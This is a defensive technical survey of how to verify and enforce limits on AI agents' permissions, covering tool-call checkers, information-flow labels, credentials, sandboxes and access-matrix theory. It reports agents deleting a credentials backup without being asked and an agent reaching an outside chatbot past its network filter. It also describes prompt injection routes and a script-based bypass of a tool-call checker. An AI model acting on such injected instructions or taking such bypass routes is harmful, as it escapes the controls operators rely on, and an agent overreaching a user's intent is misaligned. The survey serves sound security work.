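# Verifying that an AI agent can do only what its permissions allow

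## Permissions, authority and reachable actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it proposes. The model itself produces only text, some of which consists of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run one operation with stated arguments, such as reading a particular file or sending a message to a given address. The software runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. Coding agents that edit files and run programs on a developer's machine work this way, as do assistants that search a mailbox or click through a website.

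An agent's operator wants it to be able to do some things and not others. One successful run shows that the agent can read a file, but showing that it cannot requires ruling out every route to the file, including routes nobody has thought of. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". They wrote that it is hard to prove because one must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

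### The basic terms

A permission is a rule that allows a named party to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as letting a particular agent read the files in a particular folder. A policy is the full set of permissions and prohibitions that someone has approved for a deployment. Rules have no effect until an enforcement point applies them. An enforcement point is a component that checks an operation and can block it. It may be in the operating system, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the service that receives the request. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts a program's access to files, processes, devices and networks.

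Instructions to the model do not enforce permissions. An operator can tell an agent to stay out of a folder, and the agent may well comply, but the instruction cannot block it if it does not. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise says that a role prompt may steer what an agent proposes but does not by itself create an enforceable boundary.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For a rule about files, it might include the processor, the operating system and the sandbox's settings. If the guarantee also depends on the model refusing to do something, the trusted base includes the model. Christodorescu and colleagues think this is the main source of difficulty, and suspect that provable defences on such a base may be impossible. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and nobody can prove that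 a language model will always apply a rule. If a check refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%. The alternative is to leave the model out of the trusted base and assume that it might output anything.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes authority from permission with an example. Alice has permission to read a certain file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If Alice sends him the text of the file, Bob can learn its contents without having permission to read it. His authority therefore depends on both the current permissions and Alice's behavior.

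Alan Karp gave a more everyday example in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread that Nicol (2026) started. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but every visitor to the site sees its contents. Someone who looked only at the permissions might conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp added a point that is important for agents: a party's authority changes when the service it calls starts to behave differently, even if nobody changes the permissions.

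*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" for the scope of what a party may do, which is closer to a bundle of permissions. Miller and Shapiro's sense is the useful one for verification, because it covers all the effects a party can bring about, directly or through others, regardless of what its permissions allow.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

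Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which come up often in work on agents. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs an auditor has to examine when a question of misuse arises. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A system that stores the result of an earlier check has to update it when the underlying rights change.

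A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is that there is no access unless a rule grants it. This makes the other two principles easier to apply. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block something, and a user soon complains, whereas one in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for years.

Agents make least privilege harder to apply because the job is not known in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Within the user's session, the agent needs only to open that issue's page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the smallest sufficient set of permissions changes. By then the agent has read text from other people, which could influence any attempt to work out the new permissions from the agent's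 context.

Zhou and Zhang raise a different difficulty: a task may not have a single least set of permissions. An agent preparing a report might process approved records locally, or it might retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the first produces the same report with less disclosure. An operator who trims permissions to fit whatever plan the agent chose can therefore still grant too much.

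An enforcement point can check only the operations that pass through it, so mediation is incomplete if an agent can act by another route. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, governs only the tools that its operator has routed through it. If the runtime has its own built-in shell or web tool, operations made with that tool go unchecked unless the operator closes that path separately.

### Four sets of actions

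Much confusion about whether an agent "stayed within its permissions" comes from failing to distinguish four sets of actions: those the user meant to allow, those the written policy allows, those the system makes reachable, and those the agent performs. An action is reachable if some sequence of the agent's possible outputs could produce it in the deployed system, even if it never occurs. In an ideal deployment, the first three sets would be identical and would contain the fourth. In practice, any two of the four can differ.

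Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a design in which people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. Participants chose "ask" for most rules. Most of the overreach that went through did so because a user had approved it at runtime, so the agent went too far even though the rules worked as written.

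*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, and works out which of them each of 13 configurations of three coding agents could bring about. One of these agents, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that restricts its main agent's built-in file editing. Plan mode still reaches the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode, because it keeps the shell, the interface for running arbitrary commands, and those commands can also change files. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes drops from 552 to 76.

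An agent may also be unable to do something its permissions allow. For example, a rule may permit an operation on a server that the agent has no network route to. This prevents useful work but puts nothing at risk.

A user who types the Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` means to copy one file. Miller and Shapiro point out that `cp` receives only two names and must look up the files itself, so it runs with the power to read and write any file the user can. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the shell opens the two files first and passes them to `cat`. The `cat` program therefore needs access only to those two files, although ordinary systems still give it the user's full power.

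**Intended and actual actions.** In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, and a third was an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup, although no attacker was involved and no sandbox failed.

Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that allows one purchase for a task. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item. Together they can buy two items, which violates the policy even though each agent stays within its own limit.

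Qu and colleagues also ran Claude Code on paired scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with that statement and 17.1% without it. Since only the wording differed, the same actions were within reach in both cases, but logs from the runs with the statement would not have shown the overstepping actions. Saltzer and Schroeder made the general point in 1975 that normal use does not reveal improper access paths because it rarely includes attempts to use them.

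These gaps call for different remedies. The user has to judge whether a policy captures what they meant, and for that they need to see the rules in a form that makes their limits clear. An agent's actions can vary between runs and with the phrasing of a request. Before the agent runs, an operator can hope to settle only how the reachable actions compare with the written policy.

### The inclusion condition

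Zhou and Zhang put that comparison into one line:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- P is the approved policy.
- M(P) is what implements it, meaning the credentials that the operator issues and the rules that the enforcement points apply.
- E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. These are concrete events, such as a particular message going to a particular address.
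- α is a mapping that restates each concrete event in the vocabulary of the policy, for instance as "send the summary to Alice".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects, in that vocabulary, that the policy permits.
- ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right.

In words, every effect that the implemented controls allow must, once expressed in the policy's terms, be one that the policy permits.

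In their example, the condition fails even though nothing malfunctions. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the structured policy records both the content and the recipient correctly. But the credential that the system issues for the mail service grants a general permission to send mail, with none of these limits. The mail service finds the credential valid and accepts a message to Bob. α maps that message to "send to Bob", which lies outside ⟦P⟧. Checking more carefully that the credential is genuine would not help, because the credential no longer contains the limit on recipients. The service must apply that limit itself, or something else must enforce it before the request arrives.

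The inclusion doesn't require every permitted operation to be reachable, so controls that block some of them still satisfy it, though they prevent useful work. A system that blocks everything satisfies it trivially. The condition also takes P as given, so a system can satisfy it fully even if the policy was wrong from the start.

E covers the effects that the controls allow, which equals the set of reachable actions only if every path to an effect runs through the controls. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies how a system should release high-risk actions, treats this as a separate problem because a valid grant for an action does not prove that the deployed system needs the grant to act. The system might produce the same effect through another component or credential.

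Zhou and Zhang name three requirements for checking the condition mechanically. The policy and the descriptions of what tools do must use a restricted logical language in which a computer can always reach an answer. The mapping α must include every resource that a tool call might touch, even if it includes some that the call won't touch. Confinement must prevent effects that bypass the controls. Where a policy involves order or running totals, as with the single purchase, the check must cover whole histories of actions instead of individual ones.

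The second requirement is probably the hardest to meet, because it depends on knowing what tools do. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which explicitly describe the resources an operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and the changes the operation may make elsewhere. If a contract lists too many effects, it blocks legitimate work, and if it lists too few, unauthorised effects can go unnoticed. Contracts also go out of date when tools change. For example, a tool may begin to forward data to another company, which its contract doesn't list, while its name and arguments stay the same.

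A more basic obstacle is that many deployments may have no P precise enough to put into the formula. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. Formally grounded policies were prominent in the research literature but nearly absent from the commercial products.

### An example deployment

A small deployment can show these problems together. An agent that writes reports runs in a sandbox. Its policy lets it read files under `/reports`, fetch software packages from an internal mirror, and send mail to one named recipient through a mail service. The mirror can reach the internet to fetch packages it does not yet hold. The mail service can read a staff database.

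Direct reach is the set of resources and services that the agent's environment can contact without an intermediary. Besides the files, the agent can directly reach two services. Transitive reach also includes anything those services could be made to do or contact on the agent's behalf.

| Destination | Direct reach | Transitive reach, mirror can fetch from outside | Transitive reach, mirror serves only stored copies |
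|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | yes | yes | yes |
| Mail service | yes | yes | yes |
| Internet | no | yes | no |
| Staff database | no | yes | yes |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The figure of four is what Miller and Shapiro call an arrangement-only bound, because it follows from the connections alone. If the map of connections is complete, the agent cannot reach any destination that is off the list, but a destination on the list is only one it may be able to reach. The staff database is listed because the mail service can read it, which does not show that the agent could ever obtain a record. Reducing the total to three requires establishing how the mirror behaves, which adds the mirror's software and settings to the trusted base. If an administrator later lets the mirror fetch from outside, the agent's reach grows from three destinations to four even though its permissions stay the same.

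Whether the deployment satisfies the inclusion condition depends on details that the three permissions don't specify. If the mail service accepts any recipient from a holder of the agent's credential, the condition fails as it did with Alice and Bob. For the mirror, the result depends on which consequences of a request α includes. An analyst who translates every package request as "fetch from the mirror" will conclude that the condition holds. But if the mirror contacts an outside host in response, that contact is also an effect, and the policy does not permit it. Zhou and Zhang's requirement that α err on the side of inclusion favours counting that contact.

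The map of connections also needs a maintainer. *AID-Guard* (2026) requires each deployment to declare a protected effect domain, which is an inventory of the credentials, endpoints, processes and other paths that can produce the protected effects. The maintainer must update the inventory whenever any of these change, and the containment claim covers only the paths it lists. For the report-writing agent, an inventory that stopped at the sandbox boundary would list two services but miss the internet and the staff database.

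Several kinds of evidence can help show whether an agent can do only what its permissions allow. Theoretical results show for which systems and policies this question can be decided. Automated analysis of access policies and network rules computes what the written controls allow and compares it with what the operator approved. Machine-checked proofs address whether the software that applies the rules blocks what its specification requires it to block. A test that gets through the boundary shows that the agent can exceed its permissions, but a failed attempt does not rule out that another would succeed. Logs and incident reports record the actions agents performed, which are a sample of those they could perform. In certification, an independent body judges a system's design and upkeep. The most developed model for this comes from the segmentation of industrial networks.

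## How an agent's actions are limited

When the report-writing agent sends a message, the request starts as text from the model. It then becomes a tool call, runs as a process in the sandbox, gets a credential and crosses a network to the mail service. An operator can enforce permissions at any of these stages. A check near the model can use terms such as "recipient" and "file", but it applies only to requests that take the expected route. A check farther from the model can cover all traffic from the sandbox, but it may be able to use little more than the destination address.

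Most of the designs below are meant to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file so that a model reading it will follow them. The same limits apply when the model makes a mistake on its own.

### Tool calls

A tool call has a name and typed arguments, which makes it a convenient place to apply a rule. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a checker that stands between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that match. A rule that lets an agent send Slack messages to one person looks roughly like this:

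`allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }, fallback return "not allowed"`

Conditions can also compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. The checker applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an error message to the agent, which can then continue with the rest of the task. The checker does not use a language model to evaluate individual calls.

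A model writes the rules, because few people would write a new policy for every request. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data, and proposes updates as results come in. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The to-do list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes permitting those tools. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, another update restricts messages to that name. One of the recent emails then proves to contain a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may be fooled into proposing that permission too.

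Progent handles this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula about numbers, strings and similar values can be true. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If there are none, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow. This guarantee does not cover the starting policy, which may already have been too broad.

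Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

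Those runs approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdicts therefore never blocked anything, and the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. Even with updates switched off, the first policy brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. Most of the protection seems to have come from rules that the model wrote before it had read anything an attacker could have altered. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly few to read.

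Progent does not address attacks that use only permitted calls or that change only what the agent tells the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that Progent's deterministic guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, which are hard to write by hand.

The checker also relies on a tool doing what its name and arguments suggest. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `write_file` tool whose description mentions only writing a file, but whose code also sends the size of each file to a metrics service. A rule about the path would approve the call without covering the data sent to that service.

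### Credentials and delegation

When an agent uses a credential, the service that receives the request checks whether it is allowed. This catches requests that bypassed the tool-call checker, if the service enforces the credential's limits. A scoped token permits only certain operations, and a short-lived token expires after minutes or hours, which limits how long a stolen copy is useful. The service usually has no information about why the agent made a request or whether the request fits the user's task.

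Agents also pass work to other agents, and each handover could spread access further than the user intended. Some token formats prevent this by letting a holder add restrictions but never remove them. Zhou and Zhang cite a system that uses one called Macaroons. The issuer computes a signature from a secret key K and the token's identifier. To add a restriction, such as "only until noon", a holder computes a new signature from the old one:

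s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction)

HMAC is a keyed function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The holder passes on s₁ and keeps s₀. The next agent can add a further restriction in the same way, but it cannot recover s₀, so it cannot remove the existing restriction. The service, which knows K, recomputes the chain and refuses the request if any restriction is not met.

This proves that the second agent has no more scope than the first. It doesn't show whether the first agent's scope was right, and Zhou and Zhang note that in some systems a model chooses that scope by matching permissions to the task. It also doesn't cover running totals, such as the limit of one purchase. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a history and a budget for the session and rejects prohibited combinations. This lowered utility on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points, even with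 a simulated human approving actions that needed only a sign-off.

An operator can revoke a token when something goes wrong, but this stops only later requests. It does not cancel a request that the service has already accepted, and it cannot recall a message that has arrived.

Another approach is to keep secret keys away from the agent. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent job in its own small virtual machine and gives the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy outside the machine swaps in the real key, but only in one header field and only on requests to hosts that the operator has tied to that key. The proxy also blocks the placeholder if it appears elsewhere in traffic the proxy can read, and removes the key from replies.

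An agent that never holds a key can't leak it, but it can still use the key indirectly for anything the service accepts. Keeping the key from the agent therefore prevents theft more than misuse. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter version, SUDP, in which the user approves a particular operation and the component that holds the credentials, called the custodian, carries out only that operation.

### Execution

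Rules about tool calls have little grip on a shell, because the argument is itself a program. Limits on execution apply to whatever that program does. On Linux, a program gets at files, devices and the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Three kernel features restrict this:

- **Namespaces** give a process its own view of the file system, the network and the other processes. It normally has no way to name anything outside that view.
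- **System-call filters** let through only certain calls. A filter can examine numbers passed to a call but not text stored in memory, so it can stop a program from opening any file at all but cannot tell `/reports` from `/etc`.
- **Landlock** can make that distinction. A process gives up access to everything except certain directories, and neither it nor any program it starts can get that access back.

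A container combines namespaces and filters with limits on memory and processor time. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, so, as Ghosh puts it, a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them. Stronger forms of isolation put another layer between the program and that kernel.

| Form of isolation | What the program shares with the host | What has to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel restrictions alone | The kernel, plus any files and services left in view | The kernel and the rules | Someone must write rules that fit the program |
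| Container | The kernel | The kernel, the container software and its settings | Little overhead |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, but through fewer system calls | The user-space kernel and the part of the host kernel it uses | Slower system calls, and some programs do not run |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata Containers) | The processor and a few emulated devices | The processor's virtualisation features and the software that runs the machine | Memory for a second kernel, and time to start it |

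gVisor is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks its isolation below that of Kata Containers, which give each container its own virtual machine, because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. Firecracker machines start in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to Ghosh, which is fast enough to give every job a fresh one.

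The ranking in the table is a reasonable default, but it depends on the attacker and on how well each system is built. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, acknowledges that the sandbox's advantage over Apple's Seatbelt is hard to establish. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel enforces Seatbelt's rules. The comparison depends on the threat model, and the paper leaves it to a separate study.

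Tracekit Box also shows how to get work out of a sealed machine. The agent receives a copy of the project without its credential files or version history. It can change the copy freely, and its changes come back as a patch, a list of differences. A separate component approves or rejects the changes to each file before the system writes anything to the real project. The agent can therefore have a full shell without direct access to the user's files.

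Ghosh's evidence comes only from his own work as the developer. The first version passed 13 end-to-end checks on real hardware virtualisation, including one confirming that the virtual machine had no network interface. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, found nine problems, all of which he fixed. That version did not yet run Firecracker's "jailer", an extra layer of confinement around the virtual machine software. Machine-checked proofs can give stronger evidence about enforcement software, but nobody has supplied one for this system.

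Even the strongest isolation doesn't check what passes through an opening that the operator made on purpose, such as the mail sent from a machine that is allowed to reach the mail service.

### Network

Network restrictions usually start with default deny, which means the sandbox can contact only the destinations on an allowlist. A firewall can enforce the list by IP address, but many services share or change addresses, so operators often list domain names instead and route traffic through a proxy. The proxy checks each requested name against the list and, if it is allowed, makes the connection for the agent. This limits the agent only if its traffic cannot bypass the proxy.

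Name resolution, which turns a name into a numerical address, is easy to overlook. A lookup sends a message to an outside server, and the address a name points to can change from one moment to the next. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot over a path that its network filter did not cover.

In Tracekit Box, the agent's machine has no network card and doesn't look up addresses itself. It passes a hostname to the proxy on the host machine, which looks up the address once, checks it and connects to it. The proxy refuses private addresses and the ones that cloud providers use to hand out machine credentials, even if a name on the allowlist points to them. For encrypted web traffic, it also checks that the server name in the connection matches the one the agent asked for. A request to a hostname that isn't on the allowlist waits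 up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

The proxy doesn't control what the agent sends to an approved host. On most encrypted connections, it can read only the host, the port and the server name. Ghosh points out that some approved hosts, such as the public package proxy for the Go programming language, fetch things on their caller's behalf and can pass data on. The package mirror in the example deployment has this problem.

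### Information flow

The limits described so far don't track where data came from. An agent with permission to read a confidential file and send email could therefore put the file's contents in an email. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before an action uses the data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called Fides that uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text made from both. Before a tool call, Fides can apply two rules:

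1. A call with important consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it, and its arguments, came from trusted data.
2. Data may go out only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

A policy can loosen the first rule for particular arguments, such as the body of a message.

Under these rules, once an ordinary agent had read one untrusted email, its whole conversation would count as untrusted and it could take no further consequential action. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a named person on Slack. The main model fetches the emails without reading them. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise them into another variable, and then sends that variable's contents to the named person. An instruction planted in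 an email could corrupt the summary but could not change who receives it.

Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Fides can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so that untrusted data influences the next step by only one bit. Costa and colleagues consider this unlikely to carry an injection, which is probably right. But Zhou and Zhang point out that one bit can do harm if the question is whether a confidential draft has approval for release. In that case, who is entitled to answer matters more than the length of the answer.

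Costa and colleagues also ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and, from separate runs, the number of successful injections. The averages are simple means of the four task groups.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
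| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

The paper's headline result is that Fides completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks, but it completes about 34 percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent. A better model reduces this loss. In the travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised completion from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so these figures probably overstate how many tasks the checks would prevent an agent from completing today.

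AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against Fides with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and removed them because the policy had blocked the call, the policy had permitted it, or the attack had changed only some text. The reported zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, though attacks may still have influenced the agent. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

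Fides does not prevent every leak, even in principle. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these indirect flows because doing so would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read secret data.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes further in separating planning from data. One model turns the user's request into a complete program before any outside data arrives, and a second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call against the policy. Injected text can't add a step because the program is complete before the second model reads that text.

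When an agent's steps are fixed in advance, a prompt injection can still alter the values that pass through them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sends today's calendar to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three other weaknesses in CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection: it trusts the user's first prompt, its output can still be manipulated, and signals such as timing can leak information. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL's policies are local in time, which makes them a poor fit for requirements that span a whole run.

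### "Send the report", layer by layer

Suppose the example deployment uses all of these limits, and that the one permitted recipient is called Dana. The user types "send the report".

1. **Tool call.** The model proposes to read `/reports/q3.txt` and mail it to Dana. The checker compares the path and the recipient with its rules and allows both calls. It can't tell whether the user meant the second-quarter report.
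2. **Information flow.** The user asked for the message, so the decision to send it counts as trusted. The report's text stays in a variable with a list of permitted readers, and the message may go ahead if Dana is on the list. If someone has labelled the file wrongly, this check gives the wrong answer.
3. **Execution.** The sandbox lets the process open files under `/reports` and nothing else. All the reports are equally available to it.
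4. **Credential.** The process has only a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with a token that ideally permits mail to Dana and to nobody else.
5. **Network.** The proxy looks up the mail service, checks the address and connects. It has no rule about the content of the message.
6. **Mail service.** The service checks the token and delivers the message. None of the earlier checks covers what it looks up in the staff database along the way.

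Suppose the agent writes a small script that contacts the mail service directly to send Bob the report. The script never makes a `send_mail` call, so the first two checks do not apply to it. The sandbox lets the script run. Because the agent is permitted to use the mail service, the proxy allows the connection and adds the token as usual. Only the token's limits could now keep the report from reaching Bob, and they will not if the token is a general permission to send mail, as in Zhou and Zhang's example.

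An operator could close this gap by removing the agent's ability to run scripts, by putting the recipient limit into the token, or by making the tool-call checker the only component that can contact the mail service. The first option is the simplest to verify, but it won't work for an agent that needs to run scripts.

### Whether strong limits are practical

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building narrower ones. Their strictest pattern is an agent that only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. Such a customer-service agent might retrieve a link to a customer's last order or direct them to the password settings. Its list of possible actions is short, and no text in an order record can add to it. Their looser patterns let the agent do more, but keep the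 principle that untrusted text must never be able to trigger a consequential action.

Many people want agents because the work does not fit on a list of permitted actions. Coding agents need a shell, and computer-use agents operate a screen by clicking and typing. A rule about screen coordinates can't separate harmless clicks from harmful ones. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a click at given coordinates might log the user in or delete their data, depending on what is on the screen.

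Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which limits an agent in a browser by applying rules to the web requests that its clicks produce. An action's meaning is clearer in these requests than in the clicks themselves. A purchase, for example, generates a recognisable request however the agent reached the button. However, the system needs information from the people who run the website. Foerster and colleagues think this approach would be difficult to extend to whole desktops, since ordinary applications have no equivalent stream of requests to intercept.

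One design adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planning model without access to the screen writes out every step in advance, with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner. The plans are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It guarantees that the agent follows one of the branches in the plan, but misleading content on the screen can still steer the agent to the wrong branch. The test left out CaMeL's data-flow policies, which is reasonable because nobody knows how to write one for a click.

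The most convincing way to limit an agent that has a shell is to control what leaves the machine rather than judge each command. In Tracekit Box, the agent can run any command inside the machine, and the host decides which connections and returned files to allow. These limits are coarse, but they can be strong if the list of ways out of the machine is short and complete. They do not stop a harmful action that uses an approved way out, such as the message to Bob.

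**Writing policies.** Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents lack the two usual sources of a security policy. A phone app has a developer who knows what it is for and code that others can analyse, whereas an agent has only a request in ordinary language and generates its program as it runs. Progent's results show that a model can write useful policies for common tasks, but most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

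Adam and colleagues argue that users quickly switch off blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network access, when these stop them from working. They also argue that users who must approve each step tire of the prompts and may not understand the commands they are approving. They give no measurements of how often either happens, but the second point fits what Yan found about approvals under "ask" rules.

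The proposed alternative is to tailor the restriction to each call. An analysis program examines a tool's code and lists every kind of effect it could have, such as writing files or using the network. This would have revealed the metrics service in `write_file`. The program can't determine in advance which file a tool will write to, so on its own it would have to reject too much. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox, and the user's software sends a policy for that sandbox with every call, such as "write only in the workspace folder". The program also checks that the developer has wrapped every effect.

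This design depends on tool developers doing extra work, and on some way to prove that a remote server runs the same code the program analysed. Adam and colleagues have tried it on one real tool server. It is promising, but there isn't much evidence yet that developers would adopt it.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing the number of prompts by having the agent first look for a plan that fits its existing permissions and ask for more only if it finds none. A user who can approve one clearly described expansion instead of ten separate commands has less reason to turn the system off.

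These replies reduce the drawbacks of restricting an agent, but some tasks conflict directly with the restrictions. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Fides deliberately blocks these tasks, even with a better model, because its policy forbids letting untrusted files determine payments. An operator who wants the payment to go through automatically has to treat the file as trusted, and the guarantee then depends on who can write to the file.

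## What theory says can be decided about permissions

The inclusion condition compares a policy with what the controls allow, but permissions can change while a system runs. An agent may create a file and become its owner, hand a token to a second agent, or get approval for a broader rule. An operator would like to know in advance whether a series of permitted changes could give a party a permission it should never have. No program can answer this for every system, but a program can answer it, sometimes very quickly, for many systems that restrict how permissions can change.

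### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a subject, meaning an active party such as a process. Each column is an object, such as a file, and subjects count as objects too. A cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Only a fixed set of commands can change the table, and every command has the same form:

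```
command name(X1, ..., Xk)
  if   r1 in (Xs1, Xo1) and ... and rm in (Xsm, Xom)
  then op1, ..., opn
```

A command's conditions can test only whether rights are present. Its operations can enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, or create or destroy a subject or an object. A command cannot loop or call other commands.

In one example, two processes called Sam and Joe start with no files and no rights. The CREATE command makes a file and gives its creator the right `own`. The CONFER command lets a file's owner give anyone the right to read it.

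1. CREATE(Sam, Data) adds a column for the file Data and enters `own` in Sam's cell.
2. CONFER(Sam, Joe, Data) checks that Sam owns Data and enters `read` in Joe's cell.

| | Sam | Joe | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | none | none | own |
| **Joe** | none | none | read |

Step 2 is a leak, which Harrison and colleagues define as a command adding a right to a cell that did not already hold it. Leaks are not necessarily bad, since people share files on purpose. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right.

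Before step 2, Sam would want to know whether Joe could pass the access on. Sam could give it to anyone, so Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting him and other trusted parties from the matrix before running the test. Joe cannot share Data, because CONFER requires ownership and the only way to own a file is to create it. But Joe can create his own file and give himself permission to read it. If Sam asks whether `read` can leak anywhere, the answer is therefore yes even though Joe cannot share Data, so Sam has to ask about Data in particular.

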